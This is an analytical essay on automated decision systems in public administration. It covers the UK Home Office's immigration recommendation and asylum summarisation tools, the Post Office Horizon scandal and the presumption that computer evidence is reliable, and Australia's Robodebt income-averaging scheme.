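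Requiring staff to explain why they reject a recommendation could help the department find and correct bad rules. But if only one choice needs an explanation, the case is stronger for requiring it when staff accept, because accepting can lead to action against someone. Requiring it for both would remove the imbalance, although it would take longer and some staff would probably paste in stock phrases.

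Privacy International also thinks the longer time for changing a rejection pushes staff towards acceptance. This is less clear, because an unsure caseworker might prefer to reject, since that choice stays open for longer. Over time, however, the difference favours acceptance. Suppose staff accept 800 recommendations, reject 200 and later realise that 5% of each group were mistakes. If they can now change only the rejections, they can turn the ten mistaken rejections into acceptances, but the 40 mistaken acceptances remain in IPIC. Staff could presumably still stop those 40 actions in the main casework system, but only if they remembered to.

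### Pressure without a target for acceptance

The Home Office says it has no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and that it encourages them to reject a recommendation if the action isn't appropriate. This is an important difference from naviHealth, which reportedly expected its staff to keep patients' stays close to the forecast.

A target for completed cases can push staff to accept recommendations even when no target or order requires acceptance, because explaining a rejection leaves less time for the next case. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs" and asks what would stop officials from accepting recommendations simply because it's less work.

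*An inspection of the global positioning system (GPS) electronic monitoring*, based on visits in March and April 2022, provides some official evidence that the tagging programme's resources were strained. It described hard-working staff who felt well supported by their managers, but the team was understaffed, and slow government recruitment, a lack of training and an unexpectedly large number of legal challenges had hampered its work. The inspection took place in the first six months of the rollout, so conditions may have changed by the time staff carried out the 1,700 EMRT reviews in 2023.

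### Deciding whose case comes first

The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says the tool only shows caseworkers which case to prioritise. It says the tool doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and that staff don't use it for decisions to remove someone or set bail conditions. Privacy International replies that the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens already living in the UK could apply to stay after Brexit.

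Both accounts could be accurate if IPIC recommends that a caseworker consider deporting someone and an official then makes the formal decision. But the Home Office also told the ICO that accepting a recommendation means "the immigration action is appropriate". This is a judgement about what should happen to a person, which goes beyond deciding whose file to open first.

The Home Office has not said which decisions IPIC informs. When someone listed several types of decision in a freedom of information request, the department answered that the tool did not cover them. It later said that the list did not include every kind of immigration casework and that it had been right to answer only the question asked.

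Even if IPIC only put cases in order, it would have a large effect. Suppose 9,000 people are liable to the same enforcement action and staff can deal with 500 a month. The people at the bottom of the list would have almost a year and a half longer in the UK than those at the top. Caseworkers may accept every recommendation because they agree that action is appropriate in each case they see. But they never compare the person at the top with the person at the bottom, so two people in the same legal position can have very different outcomes without any caseworker having decided that they should.

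An office with more cases than its staff can handle at once has to decide which to take first. A consistent rule may well be fairer than letting each caseworker choose, and it saves caseworkers from searching for the next file. But it can also be unfair to thousands of people at once. According to Privacy International, the Home Office agreed in 2020, under threat of legal action, to withdraw an algorithm for sorting visa applications that had discriminated between nationalities.

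### Privacy International's complaint

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint about IPIC and EMRT with the ICO. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* summarises the claims. They include:

- The Home Office does not give people adequate information about how it uses their data.
- There is no clear and accessible legal basis for this use.
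- The department collects more data than is necessary and proportionate, keeps some of it too long and reuses data that it collected for other purposes.
- It did not carry out a lawful assessment of the risks to people's data, and may not have carried out any for EMRT.
- Human review is inadequate, so some decisions may be based solely on automated processing.

The complaint relies largely on documents that Privacy International and other organisations obtained through freedom of information requests. They are good evidence of how the Home Office designed the tools and what it told its staff. Privacy International says the guidance is unclear and inconsistent, and that "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It says this about both tools, but the two examples in its earlier analysis, the explanation and the time limit, concern IPIC.

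Instructions and screen designs cannot show how often staff accept recommendations, and the published summary of the complaint gives no acceptance rate for either tool. The Home Office could presumably calculate one for IPIC, because staff record their choices in it. But even a 95% rate could mean that the rules mostly select straightforward cases. The switch fraction would be more informative because it counts only cases where caseworkers first disagreed with the tool.

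The Home Office could also directly test the effect of requiring a written explanation by dropping the requirement for a month in a randomly chosen half of its teams. If those teams accepted 85% of recommendations and the others accepted 95%, the requirement would account for about one in ten of the second group's acceptances.

Without such evidence, the claim that some decisions are solely automated is the hardest to prove. The Home Office says a person reviews every IPIC recommendation before any decision that would affect a migrant, so Privacy International would have to show that some of these reviews are too superficial to count. Its complaint about missing information is much easier to support, because it doesn't depend on what caseworkers were thinking.

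Computer Weekly reported that the Information Commissioner was investigating the complaint. Privacy International has asked for an enforcement notice that would stop the Home Office from using the two tools to process personal data in immigration enforcement.

In a November 2024 case about whether the Home Office could keep documents secret, the regulator, the ICO, agreed with the department that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool and does not profile people. It relied partly on user guides, which can show that staff are free to reject recommendations but not how they use that freedom. The ICO did not decide whether the department's use of people's data was lawful.

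The regulator has already acted against the Home Office after an earlier complaint by Privacy International. In March 2024, it issued an enforcement notice and a warning over a pilot scheme that tracked up to 600 migrants with ankle tags (ICO, 2024). It found that the department had not sufficiently assessed the privacy risks or clearly told the migrants what data it was collecting and why. The ICO had been discussing the pilot with the Home Office since August 2022, about 19 months before it issued the notice.

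### Recommendations that people never hear about

Migrants are not told that the algorithms exist or how they use personal data, according to Privacy International. Someone facing removal may be able to challenge it, but they cannot tell the Home Office that IPIC selected them because of a false record if they don't know that it did.

IPIC did not require caseworkers to explain why they accepted a recommendation, which makes this worse. Suppose a lawyer obtains the complete IPIC record of a client whose caseworker accepted the recommendation. The client may need to know why, but the record may contain no reason. The caseworker might have written one elsewhere. The record should contain a reason if the caseworker rejected the recommendation, but then the client has little need of it because the action did not go ahead.

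The Home Office's main argument for secrecy is that migrants could use the information to avoid enforcement. It told the ICO that someone who knew how it prioritised cases could make sure their own case had a very low priority. Details of the tool could also reveal unannounced enforcement operations. The person who requested the documents replied that knowing what a system recommends doesn't show how it reaches the recommendation. To manipulate the result, migrants would need to know how much weight each factor carried and be able to change those factors.

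The ICO sided with the Home Office and allowed the remaining redactions. It had to find only that disclosure would be likely to damage immigration controls. The department had released more material during the case, a year after the original request.

The Home Office's argument is reasonable for withholding the detailed criteria, but much weaker for never telling individuals about a recommendation. Warning people before enforcement might lead some to disappear, but the department could tell them afterwards that a rule had selected them and which of their records it had used, without revealing the whole list of criteria. They could then at least point out that the passport on file belonged to someone else, or that the record left out their open application.

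Privacy International suggests using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's format for publishing information about such tools. A public entry would help lawyers and campaigners know what to ask about, but people could not learn from it whether the tool had recommended action in their own case.

### Summaries that recommend nothing

Software can also shape a decision without recommending one. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a March 2026 legal opinion commissioned by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, examines two Home Office tools for asylum claims. Both use generative AI to write text for the official who decides the claim.

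The official must determine whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, which depends on what the applicant has said and on conditions in the country they fled. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) summarises the applicant's information, including interviews. The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) searches information about countries. The Home Office has used APS since at least November 2025 and intended to introduce ACS in January 2026.

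Neither tool recommends granting or refusing asylum, so an acceptance rate would be meaningless. But the tools can influence what officials know. For example, an applicant might say in her interview that she attended a protest and that the police later arrested her brother. If the summary mentions the protest but not the arrest, even a careful, independent and fair official who relies on it may conclude that she is in little danger and make the wrong decision.

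In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of ACS summaries were inaccurate. The Open Rights Group opinion objects that the published information doesn't explain what counted as inaccurate or how serious the mistakes were. An invented arrest and a misspelt street name might both count. The figure would also be easier to interpret alongside an error rate for summaries that officials write themselves, because people leave things out too.

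Even less is known about the accuracy of APS. In the pilot, 5% of users were "not confident" in its accuracy, but this figure measures opinion and leaves out anyone who was confident in a wrong answer.

An official could catch many errors by checking the summary against the interview, but according to the Open Rights Group opinion, ACS summaries have no references to the original material. An official who doubts a sentence must search the transcript for its source. Omissions are harder to find because nothing in the summary shows that anything is missing. The lawyers also found no clear guidance telling officials to consider the original material in full.

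Such guidance would limit how far the tools could "aid efficiency", the Home Office's reason for introducing them. A summary could still save some time by helping an official navigate a long transcript. But much of the potential saving comes from not reading everything, and an official who hasn't read everything cannot know what the summary left out. Relying on the summary is therefore easier than checking it, just as accepting an IPIC recommendation is easier than rejecting one.

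The lawyers conclude that officials who rely on summaries and neglect the original material may make decisions that are unlawful because the process was irrational. They also argue that, without proper safeguards, such decisions would probably not be rigorous enough to satisfy Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. These are the views of lawyers who were working for a campaign group and relying on public information, not a court ruling. Their concern about checking is still persuasive because it follows from how the tools work, whatever the exact error rate.

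The applicant could often find a mistake faster than anyone else, since she knows what she said. But the Home Office doesn't show applicants the summaries, and the lawyers understand that it doesn't tell applicants about the use of AI either. If the official refuses the claim in the example, the applicant may think that the official didn't believe her about her brother's arrest. She could spend her appeal trying to prove that the arrest happened, without knowing that the official had never read about it.

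## The Post Office Horizon accounts that courts presumed correct

Unlike an asylum applicant, who may never learn that software summarised her interview, the people who ran Britain's post offices knew what figure the software had produced about them. Many were sure the figure was wrong but had no way to prove it.

Horizon is the accounting system, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, that the Post Office began introducing in its branches in 1999. It records sales, payments and deliveries of cash, and calculates how much money and stock a branch should hold. It is not an AI and does not make predictions. If a branch holds less than Horizon calculates, the difference is a shortfall. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people who ran them under contract and had to answer for shortfalls.

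Between 2000 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted 736 subpostmasters using evidence from Horizon, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office dishonesty in Horizon scandal is reason enough*. The Law Society Gazette reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, and a public inquiry later estimated about 1,000. The totals differ partly because other bodies also brought prosecutions.

### A shortfall of £24,000 that never existed

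The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) describes many faults in Horizon, including the Dalmellington bug, named after the Scottish branch where it came to light in 2015. A subpostmistress was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash at an outreach branch, a part-time service for a small community. The confirmation screen stayed open, so she pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the same delivery four times. Its accounts then showed £32,000 at the branch, although only £8,000 had arrived.

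Fujitsu found 112 similar events at 88 branches over about five years. Staff had corrected most of the errors at the time. But a subpostmaster who missed the repeated entries might have discovered only at the end of the month that £24,000 seemed to be missing.

To start a new trading period, a subpostmaster had to declare the cash in the branch and deal with any shortfall. From 2005, the two main options were to pay the money in or, for larger sums, to accept it as a debt to the Post Office. Horizon had no button for disputing the figure. Subpostmasters could phone a helpline, but they still had to complete the accounts to carry on trading normally.

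Some people who could not pay and feared losing their branch declared that the cash was there. This gave them another month, but knowingly signing a false account can be a crime. A software fault could therefore lead an honest person to commit false accounting, which the Post Office could then present as evidence of theft.

Branch operators who signed their accounts honestly could still be held liable for shortfalls. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and in 2007 the High Court ruled against him. The judge treated the accounts he had signed as binding unless he could show that they were wrong. Castleton, who had no lawyer at the trial, could not do so. The court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

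### Why "robust" proved so little

The Post Office repeatedly assured subpostmasters, courts and ministers that Horizon was robust. According to Computer Weekly, the government said the Post Office had misled it with constant reassurances that Horizon could not cause unexplained losses. These assurances sounded plausible because thousands of branches used the system every day, mostly without trouble.

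A system can be right almost all the time and still be the most likely cause of a large shortfall. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce one account a month, or 120,000 a year in total. Horizon creates a large false shortfall in one account in 5,000, and someone steals a similar sum in one account in 10,000. Horizon would then be free of such errors in 99.98% of accounts, but it would create 24 false shortfalls a year, compared with 12 real thefts. If the Post Office investigated every such shortfall, two thirds of the people it investigated would be innocent.

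These numbers are invented, and nobody could have worked out the real ones without records of Horizon's faults and of proven thefts. But they show why a jury needs to know how often a shortfall like the one in front of them comes from the software, rather than how accurate the system is in general.

### The repeal of section 69

Prosecutors in English criminal courts who wanted to rely on a computer record once had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the record's accuracy. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 imposed this requirement, as the legal commentator Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*.

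In 1995, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, consulted on changing section 69. The Post Office, which prosecuted many of its own cases, supported the change in a letter that called the existing rule "somewhat onerous". The computer scientist Steven Murdoch obtained the letter through a freedom of information request, Computer Weekly reported. The commission recommended repeal in 1997, concluding that section 69 served "no useful purpose". The Law Society Gazette writes that the Post Office "got its way", but one supportive letter does not show that the Post Office influenced the result.

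Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, just as Horizon was spreading through the branches. Computers then came back under an older common law rule, by which courts presume that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. As EMM Legal's *'Hard Cases Make Bad Laws'* explains, if the defence can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it worked.

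The presumption was extremely hard for a subpostmaster to rebut. Subpostmasters could see their own branch's transactions, but Fujitsu held the records of known errors and its engineers' reports on them. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed for a rebuttal is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. A defendant could ask for the records, but a court would want to know which fault they were supposed to reveal, and the defendant usually couldn't identify it without them. Even the 555 subpostmasters who later sued the Post Office together, with experienced lawyers, had to fight to get Fujitsu's log of known errors.

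It is unclear how much damage the presumption itself did. In *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the website Post Office Scandal, the journalist Nick Wallis writes that to the best of his knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. It may still have shaped what prosecutors prepared and what defence lawyers thought worth arguing. But the Post Office's assurances and its failure to hand over evidence would have done harm under any rule.

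Section 69 might not have stopped the prosecutions either. In 1993, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective who was familiar with a shop's tills could give evidence that they worked. If a witness from Fujitsu had told each court that Horizon was operating properly, many judges would probably have accepted that evidence.

### The cost of proving every machine sound

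The main argument for the presumption is practical, because computer records appear in a huge number of cases, including messages in rape trials and bank records in fraud trials. If prosecutors had to call an expert to vouch for every phone, till and server, trials would take longer and cost more, usually to settle something that nobody disputed. Some guilty people would escape conviction because of a missing certificate. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*, the Ministry of Justice also warned that requiring proof for any computer device could affect how quickly courts complete cases.

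The Law Commission also argued that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by mistakes in the data entered. That assumption fails for an accounting system, where a false shortfall looks exactly like missing cash, though it is reasonable for a broken breathalyser that prints nonsense. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption was questionable from the start because the commission's conclusions were wrong.

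The cost argument justifies accepting records that nobody disputes. It is much less convincing when a defendant disputes the record and there is almost no other evidence of a crime. The prosecution is then asking a court to imprison someone based on a calculation, and it should be able to afford to have that calculation properly checked.

### Seema Misra's trial

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. Horizon showed shortfalls almost from the start. She suspected employees of stealing, put in her own money and money from relatives, and declared cash that the branch did not have. When Post Office auditors arrived in January 2008, the shortfall was more than £74,000.

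The Post Office charged Misra with theft and false accounting. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, because she had signed figures she knew were untrue, but denied theft and went on trial at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010. The judge reminded the jury that there was no direct evidence of her taking any money. The prosecution inferred that she had, because the branch held less cash than Horizon showed it should have and she had concealed the shortfall.

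Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon for years, gave evidence for the prosecution. The defence's computer expert, Charles McLachlan, suggested several ways the system might have gone wrong, and Jenkins gave reasons for rejecting them. Jenkins worked for the company that ran the system and kept its fault records, while McLachlan had to form hypotheses from the limited material that the Post Office provided, though the two may have looked like equals to the jury. The defence asked for more disclosure and tried to have the case stopped, without success.

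The prosecution also argued that Misra would have noticed a computer problem. It was applying the Law Commission's assumption about detectable errors to a person whose only sign of a problem was the shortfall itself. To persuade the jury, she would have had to identify a particular fault in a system she could not inspect.

The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison for 15 months. She was eight weeks pregnant. Afterwards, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped the case would deter other defendants from attacking Horizon. The verdict had depended on trust in the system, and it gave later defendants' lawyers a reason to advise against challenging it.

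In July 2013, the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post office that Jenkins had breached an expert's duty to the court by giving evidence that omitted faults he knew about. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained this duty to him. If so, much of the blame would shift to those who instructed him, but his evidence would still have been incomplete. An engineer who helps maintain a system may know it best, but is also badly placed to judge it independently because of that involvement.

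### What guilty pleas and repayments did

Many subpostmasters never had a trial like Misra's because they pleaded guilty. The Post Office charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped the theft charge after she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money. It also expected her not to blame Horizon. She borrowed money to pay, and neighbours helped. Pleading guilty was a rational choice for someone who feared prison and could not explain the missing money, even if she had taken nothing.

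City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that of about 1,000 people prosecuted, only 50 to 60 avoided conviction. Like a high acceptance rate, this conviction rate of around 95% does not show that anyone examined the system's figures and found them sound. A guilty plea ended a case before a court had to examine them.

Each way of complying solved an immediate problem and made a later challenge harder:

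| What the subpostmaster did | Immediate benefit | Effect on a later challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the shortfall | Kept the branch open | Looked like acceptance of the debt, and sometimes left little record of it |
| Signed the accounts and accepted the debt | Gained time to pay | The Post Office could use the signature as proof of the amount |
| Declared cash that was not there | Avoided an immediate demand for money | Gave prosecutors a real false statement |
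| Pleaded guilty to false accounting | Often avoided a theft charge | Created a conviction with no trial to re-examine |

English law made guilty pleas especially hard to undo. People who plead guilty in a magistrates' court, which handles less serious cases, generally can't appeal against their conviction in the ordinary way. They need the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, to send the case back to court. People who plead guilty in the Crown Court can appeal, but they must explain why a conviction based on their own admission is unsafe.

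### The judgments of 2019 and 2021

A group of 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, first defeated the claim of Horizon's reliability in a civil case against the Post Office. On 16 December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court that the original version of Horizon, used until 2010, was not remotely robust, and that its replacement, Horizon Online, was better but still had many faults in its early years. He compared the Post Office's position to insisting that the earth is flat. He also found that faults could cause, and had caused, false shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

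The claimants succeeded where Misra had failed largely because they could obtain and analyse thousands of Fujitsu's internal records. They could also compare many branches, whereas the helpline had led some subpostmasters to believe they were the only ones with a problem. The Post Office settled for £58 million, but City AM reports that most of the money went on legal fees.

The judgment did not overturn any convictions. The CCRC sent dozens of cases back to the courts. Southwark Crown Court cleared six people in December 2020, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed another 39 convictions, including those of Misra and Hamilton. It rejected three other appeals because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those prosecutions.

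The Court of Appeal quashed the 39 convictions because the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon had made fair trials impossible, and because bringing the prosecutions at all was an "affront to the conscience of the court". The judges found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as a real loss and leaving the defendant to show otherwise. This explains how courts could act in line with the presumption that Horizon's accounts were correct without anyone mentioning it.

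The ruling also helped people who had pleaded guilty, because a guilty plea can't make a conviction safe if the prosecution should never have happened. But these people still had to show that their own case depended on Horizon, which could require documents that were ten or twenty years old.

### Why Parliament cancelled the remaining convictions

By the beginning of 2024, courts had overturned about 100 of more than 900 convictions. At roughly 100 every three years, overturning the other 800 would have taken about 24 years. The courts could have worked faster, but many people had not appealed. Some had died, some had lost their papers, and others wanted nothing more to do with the Post Office or the courts.

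A television drama about Bates's campaign caused a public outcry in January 2024, and in May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed hundreds of convictions at once without requiring anyone to apply. The Act covers theft, false accounting and similar offences allegedly committed between September 1996 and December 2018 at branches using Horizon in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland passed its own law.

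Critics reasonably objected that overturning convictions is a job for judges, and that Parliament would clear some people who really had stolen. Ministers accepted that risk and required people to sign a statement of innocence before receiving compensation for a quashed conviction. This seems the right choice, since the alternative was to leave hundreds of probably innocent people with criminal records while courts tried to identify a small number of thieves without the case files, which no longer existed.

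The Act's limits are harder to defend. It left out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld, so some people who had appealed early were worse off than people who had never appealed. It also excluded cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions, which, with support from the Post Office, prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over alleged benefit fraud. According to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), reviews of these cases were still under way in July 2026.

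It also does not cover Capture, an earlier accounting program that some branches ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it. The subpostmaster in one of these cases has died, and her elderly widower is waiting for the result. Beamish thinks there are fewer than 30 such cases, a number small enough that individual appeals would be manageable but the government could overlook them.

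### What the inquiry found, and who can still prove a loss

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the scandal, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. It concentrates on the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, and leaves much of the blame to be addressed later. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports his finding that a number of senior Post Office people, as well as Fujitsu employees, knew that the original Horizon system was capable of error. City AM quotes his conclusion that the two organisations "maintained a fiction" that Horizon's data were accurate.

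The inquiry heard from 59 people who had contemplated suicide because of their experiences, ten of whom had attempted it. Williams saw a real possibility that 13 deaths by suicide were connected to Horizon. He also criticised the Post Office and its advisers for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to compensation.

By 30 September 2026, the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is more than ten times the number of convictions, so most of the people affected were evidently never convicted, and many had instead paid the Post Office or lost their branches.

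Some subpostmasters who paid for shortfalls now struggle to prove it. The Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* describes a new process for claims with incomplete or missing records. Claimants still need evidence that a Horizon shortfall more likely than not occurred, although guidance will emphasise that less evidence than usual may sometimes be enough. That leniency is fair, because a subpostmaster who quietly made up a shortfall from the shop's till twenty years ago had little reason to keep a receipt. Those who paid most promptly may have left the least evidence, whereas the process for repaying unlawful welfare debts can start from the government's own list of debtors.

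Criminal accountability is much further off. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police said in a 2026 update that they had identified 53 people of interest and interviewed 13 under caution. They hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028 but warned that without more staff this could take up to five years longer.

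### The presumption after the call for evidence

In January 2025, the government asked for views on the presumption through the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The consultation closed on 15 April. Almost a year later, members of the House of Lords were still asking what had come of it, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

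Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Under her plan, a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This answers the cost argument well, because prosecutors would not have to prove that every phone and till worked. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, added that France, Germany and India have stricter rules than England and that their criminal courts still function.

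The minister, Baroness Levitt, called the amendment extremely important. But Arbuthnot had understood from a meeting with her that she wanted to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than legislation. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, saying that the detail of the rules and new guidance for prosecutors would be crucial. The bill became law in May. Arbuthnot complained that acting through the rules "leaves in place the absurdity" of presuming computer evidence reliable.

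New procedural rules could still help if they require prosecutors to disclose known faults and error logs. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked how a person affected by a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system". Chakrabarti's amendment would not fully solve this, because it would let courts accept evidence that nobody challenges. Jo Hamilton pleaded guilty before any court had tested Horizon's figures. A right to challenge them would have helped her only if the Post Office had been required to tell her first what it and Fujitsu knew about the system's faults.

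## Benefit decisions by data matching in Australia and South Africa

Agencies that pay benefits can often act on a computer's output without going to court, by demanding money back or refusing to pay, whereas the Post Office needed a court to imprison a subpostmaster over Horizon's figures. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme demanded repayments from people who had received benefits. In South Africa, automated checks stop people from receiving a grant meant for the very poor. Both rely on data matching, the automatic comparison of records that different organisations hold about the same person.

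### How averaging creates a false debt

Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits agency, bases each fortnight's payment on a person's income in that fortnight. The tax office usually had only a person's total income for a longer period, often a whole year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, the government began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which divides a person's total income evenly between fortnights.

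Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and lives on benefit for the other 13. Averaging spreads her total earnings of A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she is assigned A$500 in each, including those in which she earned nothing.

Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. An income of A$500 would reduce the benefit by A$200, so she appears to have received A$200 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total. She reported her income honestly and the tax office has the right total, but the debt is false. Averaging also understates what she earned while she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so the two errors don't cancel out.

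The method can also miss real overpayments. Under the same invented rule, someone on benefit all year who earned A$1,000 every second fortnight should lose A$5,850 in benefit, but averaging would deduct only A$5,200. Averaging is reliable only for people whose income hardly changes, and many people on benefits have casual or short-term jobs. In the preface to the inquiry report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

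### A debt that the recipient had to disprove

In earlier checks, Centrelink staff normally treated a mismatch with the tax data as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, Centrelink notified people of the mismatch and asked them to confirm or update their income. If they did not supply fortnightly figures, the agency could calculate a debt from the average. Recipients then had to show that the debt was wrong, much as subpostmasters had to overcome the presumption that Horizon was working properly.

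Proving past earnings was often very difficult. Someone who heard from Centrelink in 2016 about a job in 2010 needed six-year-old payslips or bank statements, and the employer might have closed. Even recipients who were sure they had reported everything correctly might not remember what they earned in a particular fortnight.

Because Centrelink was a government agency quoting the tax office's figures, recipients had good reason to think that they had made a mistake themselves, whether or not it advertised the accuracy of its calculation. A recipient could check the annual total, find that it was right and reasonably assume that the debt was right too.

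According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), many people paid, or someone else paid for them. In other cases the government recovered the money through debt collectors or by taking it from tax refunds. Payment was therefore not always voluntary, and it is poor evidence that a person accepted the debt. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that Katherine Prygodicz, who later led a class action, had twice been pursued over a debt of more than A$14,000.

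Shame may also have discouraged people from challenging their debts. In *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* (Schneider), the advocacy group Economic Justice Australia notes that the inquiry highlighted the role of stigma. Disputing a debt meant telling an employer, a lawyer or a tribunal that the government had accused you of taking too much in benefits. The inquiry also linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

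### Tribunal rulings that did not stop the scheme

Schneider notes that the inquiry found people knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that using averages in this way did not comply with the legislation. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet nevertheless stated that no new legislation was needed. In 2018, an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, but the department left that advice in draft.

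The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, also gave warnings. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that the inquiry found 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which Centrelink had calculated debts by averaging and the tribunal was therefore not satisfied that they were accurate. In another 114 cases, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances. Its members evidently did not all agree, but they decided against averaging in almost four out of five of these cases.

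In the American insurance cases, a high success rate on appeal was little evidence about patients who had not appealed, because each patient's medical needs were different. The Australian rulings had much wider implications, because if an average cannot show what one person earned in a given fortnight, it cannot show what anyone else with an uneven income earned either.

But each ruling settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily use them. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where decisions were public, but it accepted its losses and kept using averaging. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against the method in 2017, more than two years before the scheme collapsed.

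Losing these cases cost the government very little, and an agency that only has to give way to people who appeal can keep using a bad method almost indefinitely. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. At that average, cancelling the debts in all 431 cases would have cost less than A$1 million. Even at A$14,000 per debt, the total would have been about A$6 million, less than 1% of what the government recovered.

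The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. According to InQueensland, the government had expected to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million, and the scheme cost about A$971 million. The inquiry's sealed chapter, since made public, recommended investigations by bodies including the federal police and the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all these investigations have ended.

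### Refunds for people who had never appealed

Prygodicz and others brought their class action in 2019, and the government agreed to settle it in 2020. A second settlement followed in 2025. The main amounts are:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts the government claimed | about A$1.76 billion |
| Money it recovered | more than A$750 million |
| Refunds | more than A$720 million |
| Compensation in the first settlement | about A$112 million, including legal costs |
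| Compensation in the second settlement | A$475 million |

TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* describes the A$1.76 billion as money recovered. That cannot be right if the government recovered a little over A$750 million, and A$1.76 billion fits the total value of the debts much better. The article also puts the government's total repayment and compensation costs at A$2.4 billion. Refunds and compensation add up to only about A$1.3 billion, so the larger total presumably includes unpaid debts that the government cancelled.

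The fault lay in the method, so refunds could reach people who had never appealed. Nobody had to examine each person's payslips to show that an average was not evidence of a debt. The government also had records of whom it had pursued and how much each had paid. The class action covered everyone in the affected group unless they opted out, so people did not have to sue or even know that they had a case. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the first settlement also barred the government from recovering invalid debts from certain members of the group.

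The refunds and the A$112 million in interest on that money did not make up for every loss. The government's records did not show what people had lost by borrowing money to pay Centrelink or becoming ill from the stress. Claimants reopened the case in 2024 because the inquiry had uncovered important evidence that neither they nor their lawyers had seen when they settled. Like the subpostmasters, they could not judge the strength of their case until they knew what officials had known.

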